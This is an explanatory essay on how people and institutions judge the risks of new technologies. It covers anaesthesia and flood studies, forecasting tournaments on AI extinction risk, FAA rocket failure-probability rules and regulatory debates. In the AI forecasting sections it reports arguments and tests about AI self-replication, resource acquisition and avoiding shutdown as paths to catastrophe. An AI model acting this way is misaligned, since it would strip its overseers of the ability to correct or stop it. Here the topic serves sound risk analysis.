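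The late group was not necessarily reckless. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, even counting the rare loss, so a student who didn't mind a small chance of losing $15 had good reason to keep pressing it. The experiments show that the order of the information affected people's caution when it shouldn't have, but not which group was cautious enough.

Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. After the FDA put a boxed warning on the reflux drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among those already taking it. But existing patients had a better reason for their choice than the students did, because they had learned that the drug helped them and that they had tolerated it so far. Barron and colleagues say that such comparisons are only suggestive, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

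The effect matters for new technologies because warnings about them often come after some people have used them safely for years, as happened with many new drugs.

### Near misses

A *near miss*, an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, is easy to mistake for another safe outcome. NASA seems to have made this mistake with the Space Shuttle's seals before the *Challenger* accident.

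Near misses are evidence of both how often a fault occurs and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Suppose engineers expect a seal to leak on 1 flight in 100, and think it equally likely that a leak has a 1% or a 10% chance of destroying the vehicle. They would put the risk at about 1 in 1,800 per flight. If seals then leak on 14 of 24 flights without a disaster, the engineers should lower their estimate of the average chance that a leak destroys the vehicle from 5.5% to 2.9%. But leaks were far more common than expected, and if they continue at that rate, the risk is about 1 in 60 per flight, thirty times the original estimate. Someone who counted only disasters would have lowered the estimate after the same 24 flights.

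### The first flood and the next one

An actual disaster can push people's estimates too far the other way. Zeckhauser, Kousky and Pratt (2009), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, propose that the reaction depends on whether people had already experienced or considered the danger. If they had not, they overestimate the chance that it will soon happen again. For example, if the evidence justified raising the estimated probability from 0.01% to 1%, they might raise it to 5%. When a familiar danger recurs, people raise their estimate too little.

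The paper presents this as a conjecture. One reason it gives is that people treat a move away from zero as more important than an equal move between two larger numbers. For example, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a revolver than to remove one of two, although each removal lowers the chance of death by one in six. Another reason is that a first disaster suddenly makes a danger easy to imagine, while a third adds little.

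Their main evidence comes from house prices in St. Louis County, Missouri, before and after the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded in 1993. In "100-year" floodplains, where the estimated chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, sellers had to disclose the danger and buyers with mortgages had to take out flood insurance. In "500-year" floodplains, where floods are rarer, neither rule applied and few people thought about the risk. The 1993 flood covered the 100-year floodplains and much of the 500-year ones. Afterwards, prices fell by about 3% in the 500-year floodplains, whether or not a house had flooded, and hardly changed in the 100-year ones.

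A simple calculation suggests that the two changes should have been more alike. Suppose people's knowledge of each zone was equivalent to 200 years of records, with 2 floods in the 100-year zone and the equivalent of 0.4 in the other. One more flood would raise the yearly chance from 1% to about 1.5% in the first zone and from 0.2% to about 0.7% in the second. Both increases are about half a percentage point, so similar houses should lose similar amounts of value.

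The unchanged prices in the 100-year zone do look like a failure to learn. Zeckhauser and colleagues point out that two centuries of records are too short to show how often such rare floods occur, that the danger had been growing as people altered the rivers and built beside them, and that the 1993 flood was worse than any before it. But these are observed prices, not experimental results, and other explanations are possible. Many buyers in that zone were already required to have insurance. If their premiums stayed the same, the flood would have changed their costs very little, whatever they now believed about the risk.

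The evidence for overreaction in the 500-year zone is weaker still. If a flood does $30,000 of damage to a $100,000 house, raising the yearly flood risk by half a percentage point adds $150 to the expected yearly damage. A buyer who discounts future costs at 5% a year should therefore pay $3,000, or 3%, less for the house. Other assumptions could justify a larger or smaller fall. Buyers did react to the flood, but the prices don't show that they overreacted.

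The paper acknowledges that the comparison could look different in proportional terms. In its example, flood risk has already lowered prices by 18% in the 100-year zone and 1% in the other. If the first discount then tripled and the second grew fivefold, the second would have the larger proportional increase, but the first would grow by far more in dollars. This matters less in St. Louis, because prices in the 100-year zone barely moved by either measure.

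Testing the conjecture by interviewing people after a disaster is also difficult because they misremember what they used to think. In a survey of law students published in 2003, around 40% said they had estimated their personal risk from terrorism as higher before the attacks of September 11, 2001 than they did at the time of the survey. It is unlikely that so many were right, since hardly anyone had contemplated such an attack beforehand. A better test would record people's estimates before anything happened, and Zeckhauser and colleagues themselves call for laboratory studies and many more examples.

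### Who is likely to make which mistake

People who know a hazard only from a description often give a small stated probability too much weight, while people who have experienced the hazard without incident often give a small probability too little. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". An incident can then shift both groups' judgements, perhaps too far if nobody had considered the danger and too little if everybody had, though the evidence for this is thin.

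A new technology tends to divide people in this way. Its neighbours and critics have usually only read about it, while its operators have used it every day without trouble. Each group may be right to suspect the other of bias. However, most of the experiments used gambles with fixed odds, whereas a new reactor has no agreed odds of an accident. People often dislike unknown probabilities for their own sake, so the size of the effects in the laboratory does not reliably indicate their size outside it.

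Barron and Ursino describe a patient who reads before an operation that general anaesthesia kills 5.4 people in every 100,000, and thinks about cancelling. The anaesthetist, who has seen countless patients wake up, doesn't understand the worry. At that death rate, there is a 76% chance that an anaesthetist who has treated 5,000 patients has never had one die from the anaesthetic. An anaesthetist with no deaths among 5,000 patients therefore has hardly any more reason than the patient to think that the published figure is too high.

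## Forecasts of harm without precedent

Governments have to decide how much it matters that a new technology might kill a large part of humanity, but they have no published death rate like the one the patient and the anaesthetist could argue about. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated the probability of such disasters. The participants were 89 *superforecasters*, who had proven records of accuracy on short-range questions, and 80 specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

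From June to October, participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams in which they wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. They could win money for accuracy and for persuasion. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on distant questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because superforecasters scored higher by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts together.

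A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that indicate how the distant future will go.

### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median estimates for the period to 2100:

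| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The specialists in each row work in the relevant field, about 30 in AI and 13 in nuclear weapons. The organisers left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments might spread dangerous information. The figures in the pathogen row come from a survey after the tournament that only seven biology specialists answered (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

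For catastrophe, the specialists' median estimate was almost six times the superforecasters' for AI, about four times for engineered pathogens and twice for nuclear weapons. For natural pathogens, the oldest danger, the two groups nearly agreed, at 0.85% and 1%. The groups therefore disagreed more about newer dangers when forecasting catastrophe, but not when forecasting extinction, where the ratio was about 8 for AI, 7 for nuclear weapons and 100 for engineered pathogens. In a later study by the institute, summarised in PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?*, experts put the chance of a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%.

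Who took part may explain some of the difference. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists' medians therefore don't show what AI researchers or biologists in general believe.

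Neither group set its priorities by its risk estimates alone. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI, yet Hadshar and the institute's staff found that these forecasters would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. They may have thought AI was the smaller danger but the more neglected one.

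### Starting from a record of zero

Forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, most participants counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events, depending on whether they counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately. Participants who started from zero events did not agree on how to turn that into a probability. Some applied the rule of three and some named no method. One team said the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

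The forecasters cannot have derived their medians of 4% and 8% from the 77 years without a catastrophe. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years after *n* years without one is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, this is 78/156, or 50%. Jeffreys's prior gives about 29%. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at 3.9% a year, which would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely. The forecasters gave much lower figures because they reasoned about mechanism, asking how anyone could kill 800 million people without hundreds of warheads and whether smoke from burning cities would really cause a nuclear winter. Those who gave higher figures put more weight on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis.

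The biological questions covered natural diseases, which have a long record of harm, and engineered pathogens, which have almost none. Teams estimated that natural diseases had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years often enough to imply a 20% to 24% chance of it happening again by 2100. Superforecasters gave 3.63% and specialists 8.14%, mostly because medicine has improved. Engineered pathogens have never killed on that scale, but the median forecasts for them were slightly higher, at 4% and 10.25%. Both groups had a reason not to be reassured by the lack of precedent, since most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

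### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if people were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. Some participants had a more practical explanation. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory.

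Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only some of the gap between the superforecasters and the specialists. Superforecasters who answered a closing survey had given a median forecast of 0.225% in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they put the risk at 1% if machines that could fully substitute for human labour arrived by 2070. Under the same assumption, the specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

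### Which past cases count

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single subject, whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position.

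The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

Sceptics argue that many things would have to go wrong for a machine to cause human extinction. Someone would have to build a machine far more capable than people, it would have to acquire aims that conflict with human survival, every safeguard would have to fail, and the machine would then have to kill people in even the most remote places on Earth. All this would have to happen before 2100, in a world that usually changes slowly. Sceptics add that no event has yet confirmed the theory, and that long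 chains of reasoning about loosely defined concepts such as "intelligence" have often been wrong. They also point to other dangerous technologies that people have managed to control, often by noticing small failures before large ones.

The worried participants say past technologies are the wrong reference class because none of them could outthink their makers. They prefer a comparison with the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. They also argue that a machine with almost any goal would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so many different goals could bring it into conflict with people. They add that nobody knows how to give such a machine reliably safe aims, although capable researchers have tried, and that companies and countries have strong reasons not to wait until somebody does.

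The probability of a disaster that requires several steps depends on how likely each step is, as well as how many there are. Five steps have about a 0.1% chance of all happening if each has a 25% chance given the earlier ones, and about a 25% chance if each has a 76% chance. Those totals are close to the two groups' starting medians. One worried participant also argued that survival, too, requires many things to go right. The two sides disagree about what capable machines would do by default, and a person's view on that determines whether they think disaster or survival needs the long chain of steps.

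The reference classes need as much scrutiny as the theory. Humans drove many large mammals extinct but left many other species alive, and one worried participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often animals had died out once humans appeared. The sceptics' reference class has a gap like the one in the safety case for the New York collider. It can't include a technology that destroyed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

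### How much a clean record would count

The participants looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%.

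If testers find no such abilities by the end of 2030, the worried group's median estimate of disaster would fall only from 25% to 22.78%. That drop corresponds to judging a clean record 1.13 times as likely if AI is harmless as if AI will cause a disaster. Such a small change is reasonable for someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable machines, since they have little reason to be reassured by the behaviour of weaker ones. If testers did find the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

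The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or leave people very unhappy, and the worried group gave 40%. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects to have four centuries before that happens can reasonably trust trial and error far more.

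### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
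| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. But both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they had no general tendency to underrate new technology. That hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The specialists expected faster progress on each of these questions, so their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

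Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with a person's estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are no reason to prefer either group's view of catastrophe.

The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the specialists put it at 0.35%. Reaching 2030 safely would do little to show which figure is right. A reader who had thought them equally likely to be right should then be only 50.1% confident in the lower one. Even a safe century would raise confidence in the lower forecast only to about 53% if the two forecasts for that period were 2.13% and 12%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be of use.

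The errors about AI progress matter indirectly. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction when they assumed that human-level machines would arrive by 2070, so evidence of faster progress should raise their estimate somewhat. That doesn't show that the specialists' estimate is right, because a person can misjudge how soon a machine will solve Olympiad problems and still be correct about whether it will try to harm anyone.

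### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a rare asteroid strike from physics and counts of asteroids. Extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class or established theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Their success with ordinary events does not show that they are reliable about very rare ones, because a large relative error in a tiny probability hardly affects their accuracy score.

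The tournament gives them some support. According to the discussion of the institute's announcement, members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, which is plausible. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold difference between 0.38% and 3%.

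The usual reply is that a government that declines to estimate a risk must still decide what to do about it, and its decision implies some probability. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 1,000 times as much as the safeguard. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. A government that believes the safeguard would work but rejects it because of its cost is acting as though the chance is lower than that.

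The reply is correct, but the decision implies only that the chance is above or below a threshold. It doesn't make a survey median informative. Often the threshold is all that matters. Superforecasters and specialists would both buy this safeguard against an AI catastrophe, and one of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance. But if the disaster cost only 33 times as much as the safeguard, the threshold would be about 6%, between the two groups' medians, and the quality of the estimates would matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Where such policies exist, choosing them doesn't require an accurate estimate.

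Forecasters can also tie an estimate to something measurable. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology test. Both figures are still judgements, but a laboratory can run the test, so officials would know when the higher estimate applied without waiting for an epidemic.

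### What AI incident databases can add

AI has already caused many smaller harms, and several organisations keep records of them. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, gathers mostly press reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before.

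That increase could have occurred without AI becoming more harmful. If 10,000 harmful events happened in each year, and the share that reached the database rose from 1.5% to 2.3%, the count would have gone from 150 to 230. Journalists write more about AI when readers are interested in it. Volunteers also add old cases later, so the total for a past year can keep growing.

Incident counts depend on definitions as much as on collection effort. The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses software to find cases in the news, and it distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which only could have. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm as well as harm. A single entry may be a faked video of one politician or a government system that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, so the number of entries does not measure total harm.

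The hardest part of calculating an incident rate for AI is measuring exposure, or how much the technology is used. Driverless car use can be measured in miles, but AI in general has no common unit. Chatbots hold conversations, a bank's system makes lending decisions, and a video generator produces clips. Even if every company published its figures, nobody could combine them into one meaningful rate. An analyst would have to choose one kind of system and one kind of harm, then find out how much that kind of system is used.

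A database is more useful for showing that something can happen. A single report can refute the claim that a kind of failure has never occurred, even without an exposure figure, and a detailed one may show how the failure came about and what stopped it from becoming worse. The sceptics in the 2023 study wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour more than further theory. They would therefore learn more about the risk of extinction from one well-documented case of an AI system copying itself to avoid being shut down than from another thousand faked videos.

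## How regulators and insurers treat novelty

The FAA, which licenses American rocket launches, can't do without a risk estimate for a new rocket, whereas someone who doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction from AI can decline to give a number. Debris from a failed launch could hit people on the ground, so before the first flight the operator needs an estimate of how likely the rocket is to fail.

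### A failure probability for a new rocket

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements*, a commercial launch may go ahead only if expected casualties among the general public are no more than 0.0001. Suppose a rocket would cause an average of 0.0005 casualties if it failed. A 28% chance of failure would bring expected casualties to 0.00014, which is too high to launch, while a 7% chance would bring them to 0.000035, which is within the limit.

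For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for earlier vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once a vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own record. All launch licensing now follows these regulations, as the FAA (2026) announced in March.

The regulations don't prescribe a formula, but the FAA had suggested one in its 2005 guide. For a rocket's first two flights, the analyst uses the record of similar rockets to calculate a 60% two-sided confidence interval for the probability of failure, and takes the upper limit. The interval leaves 20% on each side, so if the true probability were at the upper limit, there would be only a 20% chance of seeing as few failures as the record shows. The upper limit is about 40% for experienced developers, whose observed failure rate was 28%, and about 86% for newcomers. The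 agency could then adjust the figure for a particular developer.

From the third launch, the guide switches to the new rocket's own record. If every flight has succeeded, the estimate is half the 80% upper bound on its failure probability, p. After two perfect flights, solving (1 − p)² = 0.2 gives a bound of 55%, so the estimate is 28%. After ten, the bound is 15% and the estimate is 7%.

In 2000 the agency had proposed a much cruder method. It would have assumed a failure probability of 31% for the first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15, regardless of their outcomes, and then used the observed rate. The table compares the two methods with Laplace's rule for a rocket that never fails. The guide's own table stops at the eleventh launch, so the last two figures in the guide's column come from applying its formula to later launches.

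| Flights so far, all successful | 2000 proposal | 2005 guide | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 28% | 25% |
| 5 | 31% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 31% | 7% | 8% |
| 20 | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The 2005 figures are ordinary estimates for an analyst who starts out knowing very little. They look cautious because they come from an upper bound, but halving the bound brings them close to Laplace's rule, which the agency also accepted. For the first two flights, however, raising 28% to 40% builds a margin for caution into the estimate itself.

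Under the 2000 proposal, a rocket's successes and failures would not have affected its estimated failure probability until it had flown 30 times, after which they alone would have determined it. A rocket that failed on all of its first five flights would have kept an estimate of 31%, compared with 86% under the 2005 guide. A rocket that succeeded on all of its first 30 flights would have dropped from 10% to zero, which no finite record can justify.

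But the 2005 method also changes abruptly at the third launch, when it discards everything known about similar rockets. After two successes, the estimated failure probability falls from about 86% to 28% for a new developer and from about 40% to 28% for an experienced one. Two flights are far too few to justify treating the two developers as equally risky.

### What makes a rocket new

The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance published in August 2025, would remove that break. Operators would normally keep similar rockets in the calculation after the second flight and update the result as the new rocket flew. Each similar rocket would have a weight from 0 (nothing like the new rocket) to 1 (equivalent to it).

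If 4 of 20 launches of similar rockets failed and the analyst gives each launch a weight of 0.5, the 20 launches count as 2 failures in 10. Adding two successful flights of the new rocket gives 2 failures in 12, or 17%. If 12 of the 20 had failed, the same two successes would give 6 in 12, or 50%. The 2005 guide gives 28% in both cases.

The draft also addresses when an altered rocket counts as a new one. A different type of engine, a substantially larger stage or a new heat-shield material can make earlier flights less relevant or irrelevant. A change of developer can do the same, as can combining stages that have flown before but never together. Redesigned joints, refined guidance software and repairs after an accident usually don't. The agency treats the first two versions of SpaceX's Falcon 9 as significantly different rockets.

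The FAA suggests judging similarity by the developer as well as the rocket, comparing how thoroughly developers test, how mature their safety programmes are, and whether they prefer to find faults by flying and failing. It also asks operators to check that their categories make a statistical difference. In its example, new operators failed in 19 of 67 first and second flights. The agency split these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. One group, presumably the operators with neither advantage, failed in 10 of 14 flights. The others failed in 4 of 27 and 5 of 26, rates too similar to justify separate categories. Using the 28% average for all new operators would have greatly underestimated the first group's risk and overestimated the risk for the rest.

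An operator should also score a near miss as a failure, or part of one, if the anomaly could have sent debris outside the planned area on a similar mission. For example, if a fuel leak destroys a booster only after landing but could have destroyed it during either of two earlier engine burns, the leak may count as half a failure for each burn. A rocket can therefore have a worse record than its list of completed missions suggests.

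The draft includes a test for estimates that are too low. If the latest estimate of failure was 8% per flight, and the rocket fails within eight flights of its previous failure, the operator should reconsider the method. Even if the estimate was right, about half of all second failures would trigger this test, because the rocket would have a 49% chance of failing again within eight flights. The agency describes the test as a checkpoint that need not lead to a change.

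In another example, the operator openly adds caution to the estimate. The evidence suggests that half of a rocket's failures will happen in the first stage and half in the second, give or take 10 percentage points. First-stage failures endanger the public more at Vandenberg in California, and second-stage failures do at Cape Canaveral in Florida. The operator would therefore assume that 60% of failures happen in the first stage when launching from Vandenberg and 40% when launching from Cape Canaveral. The two figures cannot both be right for the same rocket, so they are suitable for checking a safety limit but not as forecasts.

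FAA's *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) invited comments on the guidance until 24 September 2025. In April 2026, the guidance was still not on the agency's list of issued circulars, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*.

### Watching new medicines more closely

Medicines regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom respond to novelty with closer monitoring, which requires no change in the risk estimate. Many new medicines, including those with a new active substance, carry an inverted black triangle in their product information. The symbol shows that the medicine is under additional monitoring and encourages doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. In Britain, doctors should report every suspected reaction to a black-triangle medicine, but need report only serious ones for an established medicine used by adults.

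A new medicine gets the triangle because its record is short, and the triangle doesn't mean that the medicine is more dangerous than an older one. It makes side-effect reports for new and older medicines even harder to compare, because doctors report more of the new medicine's minor reactions.

### Strict rules for new risks and lenient ones for old

Regulators can also treat new and old products differently without estimating the probability of harm from either. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that American law did this systematically and often kept the more dangerous product in use as a result. His essay distinguished two kinds of regulation.

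Under *screening*, a company needs permission before it sells a product, and must show that the product is acceptably safe. The agency can refuse simply because it doesn't know enough. Under *standard setting*, companies can operate without permission, and the agency needs evidence of a significant risk before it can intervene. It usually also has to consider what the remedy would cost. Congress mostly chose screening for new things, such as food additives and nuclear plants, and standard setting for old ones, such as coal and cars.

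A product whose danger is unknown will therefore be kept off the market under screening but allowed to stay on it under standard setting. The two systems also differ in who pays for testing. Under screening, the maker pays. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and its maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker won't submit it, even if it is completely safe. The older pesticide stays on sale without passing the same tests.

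Huber thought Congress distinguished between old and new risks because legislators had noticed that cleaning up an old industry makes enemies, while people who never get a new product don't know what they have lost. He doubted that the reason was a poorer understanding of new risks, since much was still unknown about old hazards such as asbestos and wood fires.

His clearest example is the soft-drink bottle. The FDA banned bottles made of acrylonitrile plastic because traces of acrylonitrile, a carcinogen, leached into the drink. The alternative was glass. Before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. The law did not allow the agency to consider which bottle was safer. It also did not allow the agency to approve the sweetener aspartame merely because aspartame was safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept on the market.

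*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes 13,200 deaths in 2010 to air pollution from American coal plants. It attributes about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths to the Chernobyl disaster, plus roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident. Three such disasters every year would kill about 12,100 people a year, fewer than coal killed in 2010. The comparison leaves out the land and homes that people had to abandon, and the cancer figure is a projection. Even so, a regulator who considered only the dangers of nuclear power could have made American electricity deadlier by keeping coal plants open.

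Huber wanted a single agency to regulate products that can replace one another and to compare their risks directly. Some critics said that nobody can measure such risks, and he replied that in that case nobody can regulate them rationally either. Others said that some risks, such as a rare catastrophe and a steady toll of small accidents, are too different to compare. He replied that an agency that tried to respect every such difference would be paralysed, which would favour whatever is already on sale. His warning about delay is fair, but the agency would still have to decide how many scattered deaths are as bad as one disaster that empties a city.

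His claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace is less well supported. Several of the hip and knee innovations were worse than established implants, and new rockets usually fail more often than mature ones. His proposal doesn't need the claim, because a fair comparison would reject a worse new technology as readily as it accepted a better one.

A comparison can also go wrong if the new product attracts new users. Suppose an electronic cigarette did a tenth of the harm of smoking. Each smoker who switched would avoid nine tenths of the harm, and each user who would never have smoked would add one tenth. Total harm would rise if there were more than nine such users for every smoker who switched, and laboratory comparisons of the two products can't predict that ratio.

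### The case that regulators act too late

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) makes the opposite complaint, that regulators can wait too long to act on a new technology. Before an American agency can issue most rules, it has to answer public comments, set out costs and benefits, and expect to defend the rule in court. With a new technology, it often lacks the facts to do this, so it waits. One of the open questions in 2016 was whether electronic cigarettes help smokers quit. Meanwhile, the industry hires lobbyists, employs more people and gains customers who would resent a ban. By the time the evidence is good enough, the rule may be politically impossible.

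He illustrates this with a hypothetical. The United States had about 5 million mobile-phone subscribers in 1990. If someone had shown then that the phones caused cancer, Congress could probably have restricted them. Restricting them would be far harder once nearly everyone owned one, even if no company lobbied against it.

Wansley proposes letting agencies run experiments on a risky new technology and temporarily ban or limit its use elsewhere until the results are in. An agency would then have to write a rule or lift the restrictions. As with the city's new water chemical, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests produce results in time. He accepts that the plan would not suit harms that take decades to appear, or catastrophes that nobody could ethically test for. He also concedes that he cannot prove that his account of delay holds in general, and relies on case studies of fracking, electronic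 cigarettes and driverless cars.

Wansley's complaint conflicts with Huber's less than it seems to, because they concern different agencies. Huber's main examples of excessive strictness are products that need a licence, such as food additives and reactors, while Wansley's cases are technologies that could spread without one. As Huber noted, cars are regulated by setting standards, so a driverless car is a new technology in a system designed for old risks. The same legal system can therefore keep out a safer sweetener and be slow to act on a dangerous car.

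Decades ago, the British historian David Collingridge described a dilemma in which society knows too little about a new technology to control it well, but by the time it knows enough, the technology is too established to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that this dilemma is milder when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine may burn fuel differently, but chemists already know what its exhaust does to lungs, so regulators can set limits without waiting for people to fall ill. Regulators have had more trouble when the way of causing harm was itself new. If so, a design's novelty is a poor reason for special rules when existing limits already cover the harm it could do.

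Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should do much less. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press and later banned books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In 1954 a Senate committee held hearings on comic books, and publishers censored themselves to avoid regulation. He thinks that the general law of fraud, contract and injury can deal with most of what AI does, and that special rules tend to protect large companies, which can afford to comply. For example, the small social network Bluesky left Mississippi when the state required social networks to verify users' ages.

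These panics were about ideas and morals, which makes them a poor reference class for a reactor or a drug. Tort law also applies mainly after someone has been hurt and can prove who did it. Huber admired its requirement of real harm but still called it erratic and often impossible for victims to use. It is weakest against delayed harms and disasters too large for any company to pay for.

Dickinson and Wansley each worry that an industry will become too powerful to regulate well. Wansley expects that to happen when there are no rules, and Dickinson when the first rules favour the largest companies. Both could be right about the same industry at different times. These arguments concern how much evidence the law should demand and who should have to produce it, and none of them requires raising the estimated risk of a new technology.

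### What insurers charge for not knowing

Insurers lose money if they underestimate risks and lose customers if they overestimate them, so one might expect them to judge novelty more calmly than a legislature does. In research published in 1993, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros asked professional underwriters to set premiums for risks such as earthquake damage to a factory. In some versions the probability and size of the loss were well established, and in others experts disagreed about one or both.

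The underwriters charged more when the probability was ambiguous, even though the best estimate was the same. In the group's surveys from the early 1990s, the surcharge was typically around 20% to 40% when only the probability was ambiguous, and around 40% to 80% when the size of the loss was uncertain as well. Laure Cabantous and colleagues later found that French and American insurers also charged more for ambiguity. For floods and hurricanes, the Americans tended to charge more when experts gave conflicting figures than when they agreed on a vague range, but for house fires they tended to charge more when the experts agreed on a vague range.

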